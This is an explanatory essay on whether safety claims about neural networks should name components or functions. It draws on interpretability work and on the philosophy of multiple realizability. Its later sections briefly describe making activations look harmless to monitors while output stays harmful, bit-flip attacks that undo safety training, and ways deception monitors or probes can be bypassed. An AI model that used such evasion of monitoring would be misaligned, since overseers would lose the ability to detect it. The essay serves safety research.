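# Should safety claims about neural networks be about components or functions?

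## What is the difference between a claim about a component and a claim about a function?

A neural network learns its procedure from data rather than following one that a person wrote. The trained network is a very large collection of numbers, and its makers mostly cannot explain why it gives good answers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out by examining and altering the network's internals. Much of this work aims at safety. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) includes among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and modifying their internal mechanisms.

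This work and ordinary testing produce two kinds of safety claims. A component-level claim is that a named part of a given model does something, or that the model needs this part to do it ("this attention head copies the name into the answer"). A functional claim is about what the network computes or does, whichever parts do it ("the model answers with the name that occurs only once"). The same experiment is often used to support both, and it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing. A component-level claim can fail because the network may behave as before after losing the part that seemed responsible, or because further training may restore what an edit removed. A functional claim can remain true through such changes, but it may be too vague for any experiment to count against it.

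### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which it updates layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and carries information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. An MLP works at one position at a time. It expands the vector into a much larger set of values, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them and compresses the result back to the vector's original size.

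Heads and MLPs all read from the residual stream and add their outputs to it. If one ignores a rescaling step, then, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, the stream is a plain sum:

stream after layer n = starting vector + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + … + Attnₙ + MLPₙ

Here Attn₁ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer 1, and so on. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can subtract one head's contribution. But every later part of the model takes the altered stream as input and may produce a different output, so the heads are not independent.

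A component is any identifiable part of one trained network, such as a head, a neuron or a whole layer. A direction in activation space also counts. It is a fixed pattern across many of the stream's numbers, and it can be strongly or weakly present on a given input. Researchers turned to directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. They commonly find useful directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that neurons, heads or layers are the natural units of a network. The case against neurons has since weakened somewhat. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do, and that about a hundred neurons are enough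 to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that a researcher claims is responsible for a particular behaviour. Its apparent size depends on what one counts as a unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models that have between 234 and 1,188 parts when the units are attention heads and whole MLPs, and between about 229,000 and 350,000 when they are MLP neurons.

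### The running example

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

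Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, drops any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. They then assigned attention heads to these steps. In their notation, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Step | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the repeated name | Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and record its position |
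| Notice the repeated name, by a longer route | Previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11, feeding induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 | Mark the word after the first "John", then find that mark from the second "John" |
| Drop it | S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 | At the end of the prompt, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Output the other name | Name mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |

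The full circuit has 26 heads. Two of them make the right answer less likely, and eight are "backup" heads that take over from the name movers when an experimenter disables them.

Some of the evidence is about the heads themselves. When Wang and colleagues passed names through the part of a name mover that determines what it writes, the same name came out among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Another test is about the algorithm. If the model works by finding the name that does not repeat, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. The researchers inserted sentences like "Mary had a good day" into the middle of the prompt, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. They concede that one could have thought of these sentences without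 knowing the circuit. A model that went through the same steps with different heads should make the same errors, so the result supports the functional claim more directly than it supports the list of heads.

### Ablation and patching

Most component-level claims rest on ablation, in which the experimenter replaces a component's output during a run and observes what changes. The replacement can be zero, an average or a value from another input, and this choice affects the result more than one might expect.

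Zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero, is the simplest method, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later parts may rely on the component's usual value. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average over a reference set of inputs, which removes only the information that varies across the set. Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with three different names because one name always repeats in the IOI sentences, so an average over those would have kept the information that a name repeats. Resample ablation substitutes the component's value on another input.

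These methods can give conflicting results. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, identified twelve MLP neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, using a task where the model chooses between two capital cities. Zeroing them cut the right answer's margin over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had no effect. But replacing the original twelve neurons' values with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their values hardly vary between questions, so zeroing them removes a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, and there is no evidence that it removes information about a particular capital, such as Paris. The study was small (ten questions, then ten more), but it shows why the claim "the model needs these neurons" is incomplete unless it specifies what the experimenter replaced their values with.

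Activation patching turns resampling into a controlled comparison. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one chosen activation with the saved one. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the component that produced that activation handles information about the landmark. The comparison will not detect components that respond to the text being in English, since both prompts are in English.

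Patching can be done in two directions. Copying activations from a run on an altered prompt into the original run ("noising") shows what breaks the behaviour. Copying them from the original run into the altered one ("denoising") shows what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric.

### One safety claim in three forms

Suppose a developer wants to assure a regulator that a chat model will not explain how to make a nerve agent. The developer could make any of these claims (the case is invented):

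- Component-level: in this checkpoint, meaning this saved set of weights, one direction in the residual stream at layer 14 makes the model refuse nerve-agent requests.
- Algorithmic: the model works out whether a request is for a nerve agent, however the user words it, and the result decides whether it refuses.
- Behavioural: on a published list of 5,000 nerve-agent requests in twelve languages, the model refuses all but five at most.

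The algorithmic and behavioural claims are both functional, since neither names a part. If someone ablates the direction at layer 14 and the refusals continue, that is evidence against the component-level claim, though the model may be just as safe as before. Anyone with the list can check the behavioural claim, but it doesn't cover requests outside the list or specify how the model gets its answers. As Barez and colleagues point out, two models with identical outputs may compute them differently, one by a robust rule and the other by a brittle shortcut. The algorithmic claim also covers wordings that nobody has tried. To test it, a researcher has to find the intermediate result in the network and show that changing it changes the answer. Causal abstraction is a framework for this kind of test.

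The division resembles one that the neuroscientist David Marr drew for any system that processes information. Marr's computational level concerns what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. In a cash register, for example, addition is the computation, adding decimal numerals from the right and carrying is one possible algorithm, and gears or silicon could be the implementation (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024).

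Marr's levels fit claims about networks well but not exactly. A behavioural claim belongs at the computational level but covers only a small part of it, since it records outputs over a stated set of inputs and leaves out what the computation is for. Researchers also disagree about where heads and circuits belong. He and colleagues put them at the implementation level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use implementation to mean the matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them. They say that researchers already know essentially everything about this level and that interpretability looks for explanations at higher levels. They also require that an algorithmic explanation have the right steps and that its intermediate values match the model's activations layer by layer, which ties the algorithm to places in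 the network. The scheme of He and colleagues seems more useful for safety claims, because it separates which steps a model takes from which heads carry them out.

Even so, the distinction is not always clear. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and a learned feature is a good example. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects that concept's expression. So a feature has a location, like a head, but is named for its role. "The refusal feature is inactive" therefore asserts both that a certain direction is weakly present and that this direction represents refusal, and either assertion can be wrong while the other is right.

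Whether the claim about the component or the claim about the function is less certain probably depends on how the researchers arrived at them. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish work that starts from a component and looks for its role from work that starts from a concept and looks for a matching component. In the first kind, the label given to the component is the guess. In the second, finding one matching component does not show that there are no others. Barez and colleagues warn, for example, that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

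### Sufficient, necessary, exclusive

Almost every component-level claim is ambiguous. "This component does X" can mean that the component can do X on its own, that the network can't do X without it, or that nothing else in the network does X.

Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that a component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, and vice versa. In an AND gate, component C fires only if both A and B are intact. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so each is necessary. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted. In an OR gate, C fires if either A or B is intact. Denoising either one restores the behaviour, so each is sufficient. But noising A alone changes nothing, so an experimenter who used only that test would conclude that A is irrelevant. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026)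 makes the same point about learned features, noting that redundant pathways can make a feature the model uses look unnecessary.

Sufficiency is the easiest of the three to show, and it establishes the least. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside their circuit and found that the remainder kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. (They left all the MLPs in place, which the model needs for the task.) A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came even closer to the full model, so this score cannot be used to judge whether a circuit is complete. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes a further weakness of patching, which is that an inserted activation can change the answer through a route that was dormant before the experiment. The experimenter can then use the patch to control the behaviour but will be misled about how the model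 normally produces it.

Showing that a component is necessary is more informative, but an experiment tests necessity only relative to one replacement value and one set of prompts. A necessary component also may not be doing the job in question. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) notes that necessity leaves open what information a component carries and why the model needs it. Across six tasks and five models, Li and Subramani compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs with the damage from ablating the circuits of the other tasks. Ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more under one method of finding circuits, and by 5.4 points more under another, so most of the components they had found were necessary for nearly every task.

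Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are even stricter than Heimersheim and Nanda. They treat necessity as a claim about what would have happened on a particular input, which an average effect over many prompts does not settle. This distinction is important in safety work because an average can hide the effect on the prompt that matters.

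Exclusivity is the claim that no route around the component produces the behaviour. Necessity under all conditions would imply exclusivity, but experiments show necessity only under the conditions they test. A claim of exclusivity must also cover other inputs, other ablations and, for an edit meant to last, further training. Exclusivity can fail even for components that normally do the work. In the IOI circuit, the three name movers normally do the last step of the task, but when Wang and colleagues disabled all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

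Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for what they called completeness, which requires the gap |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit, where F is the average logit difference, C is the circuit and M is the whole model. The circuit and the model should perform about equally well after the same components are removed. If the model performs better, something outside the circuit is helping. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they could only test a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but when they searched for subsets with large gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

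A complete search is possible when the group of neurons is small. In a second experiment, Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons chosen for their ability to change a model's answer to a two-step question. In many cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change the answer on its own. The search did not cover the many thousands of neurons outside the twelve.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers who patch activations rarely state the assumptions they need, above all that the chosen components account for all causal pathways. They cite the IOI work by Wang and colleagues as an example. That is a little harsh, since Wang and colleagues devised the completeness test and reported that their circuit failed its hardest version. But the broader complaint has some support from Joshi and colleagues, who reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers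 and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. One gap they describe is between evidence for "a circuit" and a claim about "the circuit".

How much of this a safety case needs depends on its purpose. A developer who wants a model to refuse more often can add a direction to its activations, and this only has to work on the relevant inputs without too much collateral damage. To remove a capability, however, the developer needs exclusivity, because deleting one route to the nerve-agent recipe achieves little if the network has a second or can easily learn one.

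The same distinction applies to monitoring. An alarm that goes off when a "deception" feature is active can be useful even if the feature is active in only some of the model's deceptions. But concluding that the model isn't being deceptive because the alarm hasn't gone off assumes that it has no way to deceive without that feature.

Auditors who confirm one hidden behaviour have a finding, even if they missed others. Showing that a network has no hidden behaviours is much harder. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, and that verifying its absence requires mechanistic analysis. But inspecting some components and finding nothing does not establish absence any more than trying some prompts and finding nothing does, unless the auditors can also show that no other components could produce the behaviour.

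## What does the philosophy of multiple realizability establish?

Multiple realizability is the thesis that relevantly different things can carry out the same function. Whatever carries out the function in a particular system is its realizer in that system. Humans, for example, remember things using the hippocampus, and bees using structures called mushroom bodies. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the two as very different. Philosophers of mind wanted to know whether psychology reduces to brain science, so since the 1960s they have argued about whether one mental function can have several different physical bases. An auditor who asks whether other components could produce a behaviour is asking a narrower version of that question, and only some of the philosophers' arguments apply to it.

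### Putnam's argument

In the 1950s several philosophers held that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, in the way that water is H₂O. Hilary Putnam attacked this identity theory in 1967, in a paper now better known by its later title, *The nature of mental states* (1975). If pain is a brain state, Putnam reasoned, there must be some physical-chemical state that an organism is in when it feels pain and never otherwise. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to share it, and so would any extraterrestrial that can feel pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the argument in this form:

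1. Distinct physical kinds can realize some mental kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, it cannot be identical to any one of them.
3. So some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid. The second premise is hard to fault, because if pain were one brain state, a creature without that state could not be in pain. Putnam treated the first premise as an empirical hypothesis. He conceded that evolution might have produced the same physical basis for pain everywhere, as it produced nearly identical eyes in octopuses and mammals from different kinds of cells. But the identity theory covers every psychological state, so it would be refuted if even one state, such as hunger, had different physical bases in two species. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there was such a state.

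Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state, defined by its place in a table that lists, for each combination of internal state and sensory input, how likely each next state and each output is. An organism is in pain if it is in a state with the right place in such a table, whatever the organism is made of. Algorithmic claims about neural networks have the same form, since they identify an intermediate result by its causes and effects. Putnam admitted that everything fits some table under some description, and algorithmic claims share this weakness. "The model computes X" therefore has very little content until someone specifies the steps and which states of the network correspond to them.

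Putnam later used the same argument against functional states. Two systems might share a mental state but differ in their computational states, just as they might differ in their physical parts. Similarly, two models might refuse nerve-agent requests through different steps, so an algorithmic claim true of one could be false of the other.

### Types, tokens and long disjunctions

In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor extended the argument from psychology to every science above physics. His argument depends on the difference between types and tokens. The string "1 1 2", for example, contains three numerals (tokens) of two types. Fodor accepts that every token event in psychology or economics is also a physical event, but denies that each type of event in these sciences matches a type in physics, which reduction would require.

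Suppose psychology has a law that S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations. To reduce it to physics, one needs "bridge laws" that equate S₁ with a physical kind P₁ and S₂ with a physical kind P₂, plus a physical law that P₁ brings about P₂. But if S₁ has several realizers, its bridge law becomes a disjunction:

S₁ ↔ (Pₐ or P_b or P_c or …)

Fodor doubts that physics has any laws about the kind on the right-hand side. His example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. It applies to monetary exchanges, which people have made with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", and would leave out whatever makes them interesting to an economist.

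Indirect object identification is a similar case. "The model outputs the name that occurs only once" could be true of GPT-2 small and of many later models. The equivalent statement about components would list different heads for each model, beginning "heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in GPT-2 small, or …" Even if the whole list were correct, it would not help anyone predict which heads perform the task in the next model.

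For safety purposes, though, a disjunction is often good enough. An alarm that goes off when any of three directions is active can work well, even if the three have nothing else in common and no scientific law covers them. It could fail if there were a fourth direction that nobody had found. Fodor objects that the items in the disjunction don't form a natural kind, but a developer mostly needs to know whether the list is complete.

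### From species to a single brain

The octopus argument compares different systems, whereas a component-level claim is about one trained network. The claim that head 9.9 copies names in GPT-2 small is only about that model, so finding that another model uses other heads does not count against it. Multiple realizability threatens the claim only if the component that copies names varies within GPT-2 small.

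Several philosophers argued that a mental state can be realized in different ways even within a single species. Ned Block made this argument in 1978, and Ronald Endicott supported it in 1993 with evidence that different neural structures can come to serve a function after injury, during development or when the demands of a task change. Terence Horgan went further in 1993, suggesting that one person's brain might have several ways to realize the same state at a single moment. "Multiple realizability might well begin at home", he wrote, though he stressed that nobody knew whether it did.

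These versions of the thesis put different claims about networks at risk:

| Where the realizer varies | Example from the debate | Counterpart in neural networks | Claim at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between kinds of system | Pain in humans and octopuses | Two architectures | All models do this with the same sort of component |
| Between individuals | Two people who use different brain areas for one task | Two training runs of one architecture | The component found in one run does the same job in another |
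| Within an individual over time | Recovery after brain damage | Two checkpoints of one model | The component will still do this after more training |
| Within an individual at one moment | Horgan's possibility | Two routes in one checkpoint | Nothing else in this model does this |

Biologists call some of this variation degeneracy, the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. Carrie Figdor (2010) brought the idea into the philosophical debate from biology, by way of cognitive neuroscience. In brain-imaging studies, the active areas often differ between people doing the same task, or between one person's repeated attempts. Figdor sorted the cases that count as multiple realization from those that don't, and concluded that multiple realizability is a viable empirical hypothesis. That is a much weaker claim than Putnam's "overwhelmingly probable", and it seems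 about right for a single brain. Experiments are likewise needed to find out whether a particular neural network has two routes to the same behaviour.

### Local reduction

David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969 that identity theorists can accept that pain is one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, if they claim only one state per kind of nervous system. He compared this to a lottery. "There is only one winning number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" seem inconsistent, but all three can be true if there is one winner per week, and 03 won this week and 61 last week.

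Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, gave this reply a general form. If a system has a mental property M, there is a structure type T to which it belongs and a physical property P such that, as a matter of law:

any system of type T has M at a time if and only if it has P at that time

A claim that a component is both necessary and sufficient for a function has this form, with T narrowed to a single checkpoint. The reply fully answers the octopus argument, because it allows realizers to vary between structures.

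Restricting claims to one type of structure works less well when a single system varies. Kim allows that the basis of pain might change in one organism over time, and says that the organism then belongs to different structure types at different times. This is consistent, but a correlation that holds only for one person on one afternoon is of little use to science. The problem is less serious for networks than for brains, because a developer can freeze a checkpoint and run any number of identical copies. A fact about one set of weights may therefore cover every conversation users have with a product for months. But narrowing a claim further, to one checkpoint on one prompt, would make it nearly useless, as it does for brains.

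Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer had proposed that a realizer need only be sufficient for the state it realizes. Kim objected that someone who designs a system to have a certain psychology must control when each state is absent as well as when it is present, and for this they need a physical condition that is both necessary and sufficient for the state in that system. If the system has alternative mechanisms for one state, the condition is that at least one of them is active. This amounts to exclusivity, since the list of mechanisms must be complete. Kim remarks that it makes no difference to the metaphysics if the list is infinite or open-ended, but an auditor can't check an open-ended list.

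John Bickle (1998) argued that reduction is possible even when a property's physical realization constantly varies within one system. For example, the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Three molecules with energies of 1, 5 and 6 units have the same mean as three with 4 units each, and a real gas has indefinitely many arrangements with the same mean. Physicists still treat temperature as a textbook case of reduction, because one formula covers all the arrangements.

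This shows that variation in the parts doesn't rule out a simple lower-level account. A transformer's logits depend on the sum in the residual stream, so a researcher could sometimes state the quantity that matters without saying which heads contributed to it. But Bickle's reply depends on having a formula, and in physics the formula changes with the domain, because temperature is a different quantity in a solid, in a plasma and in a vacuum. Nobody has a comparable formula for deception, so for now the example is only a reason to look for one.

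### Breadth and depth

Many opponents of reduction also thought that higher-level explanations were better. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn (1984) described a pedestrian in the United States who sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows what the pedestrian saw and intends can predict that the next digit will be 1. An observer who followed only neurons and muscles would miss the pattern, because people can learn the emergency number and notice a crash in indefinitely many physiological ways.

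Elliott Sober replied in 1999 that scientists want explanations with depth as well as breadth, and that no objective rule ranks one above the other. A lower-level explanation covers fewer cases but in more detail. Sober added that anyone who accepts multiple realizability already assumes that the lower-level facts determine the higher-level ones. That assumption holds for a neural network, because the weights and the input determine the logits.

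Sober seems right, so multiple realizability gives no general reason to prefer safety claims about functions to claims about components. An algorithmic claim may be a better guide to how a model will respond to untried wordings, but an engineer who wants to edit the model has to know where the result is located in that model's weights.

### Is it the same function?

The replies so far accept that functions are multiply realizable, but critics have increasingly questioned this since about 1990. Mark Couch (2004) pointed out that multiple realization requires the physical states to differ in type and the functions to be the same in type. Putnam had described the octopus eye as nearly identical in structure to ours, but Couch notes that octopus and primate eyes have different visual pigments and retinas and focus light in different ways. They also respond to different stimuli and at different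 speeds, so their functions are similar rather than identical.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) suspected that the case for multiple realizability depends on describing pain coarsely, so that an octopus and a human can share it, and brains finely, so that any difference between their brains counts as a different realization. They claimed that if one describes both at the same grain, type identities between mind and brain appear across species. As evidence, they noted that neuroscientists learn about human vision by studying macaques, which would be puzzling if each species saw by different means. Two objections weaken this evidence. Lawrence Shapiro argued that their examples compare brain structures that different species inherited from a common ancestor, where one would expect the least variation. Kenneth Aizawa denied that multiple realization would stop anyone from comparing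 brains.

The warning about grain still applies to networks. "Refuses dangerous requests" is a coarse description and "head 9.6" is a fine one, so a mismatch between them is almost guaranteed. If the second description is coarsened to "a few late attention heads that copy names", many models may turn out to share the same mechanism. But this description picks out the heads by what they do, so it is now a functional claim, and an engineer can't use it alone to determine which head to delete.

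Shapiro's own argument, from 2000, is a dilemma. If two devices differ only in properties that make no difference to how they do their job, they are not different realizations of anything. A steel waiter's corkscrew and an aluminium one, for example, remove a cork in the same way. If the devices do differ in properties that matter for the job, Shapiro argues that they are different kinds of thing with no interesting kind in common, because few laws will be true of both except "numbingly dull" ones, such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

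In later work with Thomas Polger, Shapiro allowed that some cases do qualify. Polger and Shapiro, in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, list four conditions for two things to be multiple realizations of a kind:

- One scientific classification puts them in the same kind.
- Another classification puts them in different kinds.
- Some of the same factors lead to both verdicts.
- The difference between them goes beyond ordinary variation among members of the shared kind.

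Two crows' wings fail the test for multiple realization if they differ only in their number of feathers. Camera eyes and compound eyes pass because they form images in different ways. Daniel Weiskopf argues from comparisons of early vision across species that mechanisms that are distinct even by the critics' standards often converge on the same functional properties.

The first half of Shapiro's dilemma applies to the backup heads in GPT-2 small. If they copy the name to the output just as the name movers do, the two sets of heads differ only as an aluminium corkscrew differs from a steel one, and Shapiro could fairly say that the function has one kind of realizer here. That should satisfy a philosopher who wants to reduce functions to mechanisms. The algorithmic claim is also safe, since the steps are the same. Polger and Shapiro set such differences aside as mere variation, but the component-level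 claim still fails, because removing the name movers won't remove the capability if the backup heads can do the same job.

The second half of the dilemma is less of a problem for safety than for science, because a regulator may need only a dull generalization. If every model in a group will explain how to make a nerve agent, that fact adds nothing to psychology or physics, but it is reason enough to keep all of them off the market.

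Colin Klein (2008) makes a related point that does cause difficulty for functional claims. Engineers call both steel and glass brittle, but few discoveries about brittle steel carry over to brittle glass. Similarly, if two models refuse by different mechanisms, a discovery about how refusal fails in one may not carry over to the other. Evidence that they refuse nerve-agent requests therefore has to be collected for each model separately. Kim had drawn the stronger conclusion that multiply realized kinds are not proper scientific kinds, which McClamrock disputes in *Emergence Unscathed*. Safety claims don't depend on this dispute, because a model can be tested for refusal without showing that refusal is a scientific kind.

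### Plasticity

Recovery from brain damage seems to be the clearest evidence that one individual can realize a function in different ways, though philosophers dispute it. Ned Block and Fodor appealed to plasticity in 1972, and Endicott later added detail. Kim and Bickle answered that recovery follows a regular course, through mechanisms that species share, and that recovered functions, such as speech or limb movement, are usually much worse than the originals. If the function is no longer the same, the case fails Couch's second test.

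In the most discussed experiment, researchers rerouted ferrets' visual nerves early in development so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex, and the ferrets could still see to some extent. Critics pointed out that the rewired ferrets were significantly worse than normal ones at telling visual stimuli apart, so the function was not quite the same. They also pointed out that the ferrets' auditory cortex had developed some anatomical features of visual cortex, so the realizer was not entirely different.

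Aizawa, in an exchange with Polger and Shapiro, called the rewired ferrets an unpromising example to generalize from. Animals have evolved to cope with growth, but ferrets have not evolved to cope with having their brains rewired. The vestibulo-ocular reflex, for instance, keeps an image steady on the retina while the head moves, and it must keep working as the head grows between infancy and adulthood. Aizawa expects to find multiple realization in cases like this, where natural selection has favoured a constant result from changing parts. He calls the general pattern "compensatory differences", meaning that a change in one property makes up for a change in another. In a transformer, for example, two heads might add 3 and 1 to a logit in one checkpoint and 1 and 3 in the next. The total is 4 both times, so the complaint about degraded function doesn't apply.

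Polger and Shapiro replied that such cases don't count as multiple realization, because multiple realization was supposed to block reduction and nobody has thought this sort of variation does. They are probably right that it doesn't block reduction, because one formula (here, the sum) covers all the cases, as one does for temperature. But whether to call these cases multiple realization is a decision about what the term should mean, and a researcher who reported that the first head contributes 3 would be wrong about the second checkpoint either way.

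Degraded function is easier to handle in a safety claim than it was for the philosophers, because the claim can specify how much of the function has to remain. For example, "the model can no longer give a working recipe" may be true of a model that retains some of the relevant chemistry, but "the model has lost this knowledge" would be false. The recovered function is also not always much worse, as GPT-2 small did almost as well at its task without the three name movers.

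### The argument applied to neural networks

MoSSAIC (Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities), a research project led by Matt Farr, has applied the idea to AI safety. According to Farr's funding request on Manifund, *Retroactive funding for developing new substrate flexible risk threat model*, the work has appeared at AI safety conferences, and BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, has added it to its technical curriculum.

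The project's target is what Farr's group calls the causal-mechanistic paradigm. This is the belief that researchers can decompose an AI system into small causal components and use them to build precise explanations of its behaviour. The group thinks that safety work of this kind makes two assumptions: that the structure of AI systems will remain stable enough for current techniques to apply, and that this structure is a reliable guide to what the systems will do. One can reconstruct the case against these assumptions in four steps:

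1. If a function can have many realizers, knowing one of them is not enough to know whether a system will perform the function.
2. Neural networks can realize the same function in many ways.
3. As AI systems become more capable, their realizers will change more, and people will find the changes harder to follow.
4. So safety assurances that rest on identified internal structures will become less reliable.

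The first step is the philosophical premise, and nothing in the debate since Putnam gives a reason to reject it. The second is empirical, and the third is a forecast. For the second step, Farr's group relies on two experiments. Bailey and colleagues (2024) made a model's activations look harmless to monitors while its output stayed harmful, and McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that later layers partly compensate when an experimenter removes an earlier one.

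In the forecast, the group provisionally defines a substrate as the programmable environment in which a system is implemented. In Marr's terms, this includes the algorithm as well as the hardware. Substrate-flexible risk is the risk that a dangerous function survives a change of substrate while the safeguards built for the old one stop working. In one scenario, developers give a model external memory and tools, and the plans that a probe used to detect in its activations end up in a text file. Other scenarios involve a new architecture that AI systems helped design, a system that modifies itself, or several systems that each hold a harmless-looking piece of a harmful plan.

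Developers often convert a model's weights to a less precise number format to save memory. Zahran and colleagues (2025) searched for the small number of stored bits an attacker would have to flip to undo a model's safety training. In a 16-bit format and a 4-bit format, the successful attacks clustered in the part of the attention heads that determines what they copy. In two 8-bit formats, they clustered in the MLPs. So a claim about which components are most vulnerable can be true of one stored copy of a model and false of another.

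Kim would reply by limiting the claim to a particular structure. If a claim covers one checkpoint, in one number format and with one set of tools, changing any of these doesn't make it false. The claim no longer applies, and someone has to do the work again. This reply is adequate whenever people know that the system has changed, but it doesn't help when a system changes itself unnoticed. It also leaves the problem of several realizers within one fixed checkpoint. Kim would ask for a complete list of them, which the experiment by Bailey and colleagues suggests could be very long.

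Behavioural claims also require the work to be repeated. A model that refuses every request on a published list may stop refusing when someone gives it new tools, so a behavioural claim needs the same indexing as a component-level one. Farr's group accepts that much of its threat model applies to other kinds of safety work. The argument is therefore a much stronger reason to re-examine safety claims after a change than to replace component-level claims with functional ones.

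Shapiro would ask whether the function stayed the same. In the attacks on monitors, the output remained harmful, but the model may have reached it by different steps, and Polger and Shapiro insist that identical behaviour doesn't establish an identical underlying function. The compensation for missing layers was only partial, so the objection raised against the rewired ferrets applies here too. These are reasonable doubts about whether the experiments show multiple realizability in the philosophers' sense, but they do little to reassure a developer, because a harmful answer is harmful whichever steps led to it.

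The project seems to have attracted endorsements but no published criticism so far. Two people recommend the work on its Manifund page, and one of them, Aditya Adiga, also contributed to it. The forecast most needs outside scrutiny, because the argument depends mostly on it and it has the least evidence behind it. Farr's group concedes that architecture changes have been fairly minor so far and that interpretability researchers have managed to adapt. The Mamba architecture, for instance, processes text without explicit attention. Researchers found that its computation is mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of attention, and they could use modified versions of their transformer tools on it.

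## Do networks compensate when a component is removed?

The simplest way to test whether a trained network can carry out a function with different parts is to disable a component and see whether later components make up for the loss. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Unlike recovery through retraining, it happens without any change to the weights. Experiments since 2022 have found self-repair in many models. It is usually partial, and much of it does not come from a backup component taking over, so how it counts against a component-level claim can depend on its cause.

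### Direct and total effects

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much one component adds to a token's logit, which is the component's direct effect. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the researcher replaces the component's output and lets every later part of the model recompute.

One would expect an ablation to do at least as much damage as the direct effect suggests. It removes the component's own contribution, and it may also deprive later components of something they need. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the reverse for most prompts and layers in a model with 7 billion parameters. The later components must therefore have changed what they added. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn this gap into a measure:

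self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer. Ablating it reduces its direct effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

This figure is a net effect, so it can hide changes that cancel out if some later components do worse after the ablation while others do better. The measure also suits some components better than others. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work mainly by redirecting the attention of the name movers, so their direct effect on the answer is a poor measure of their importance.

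### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

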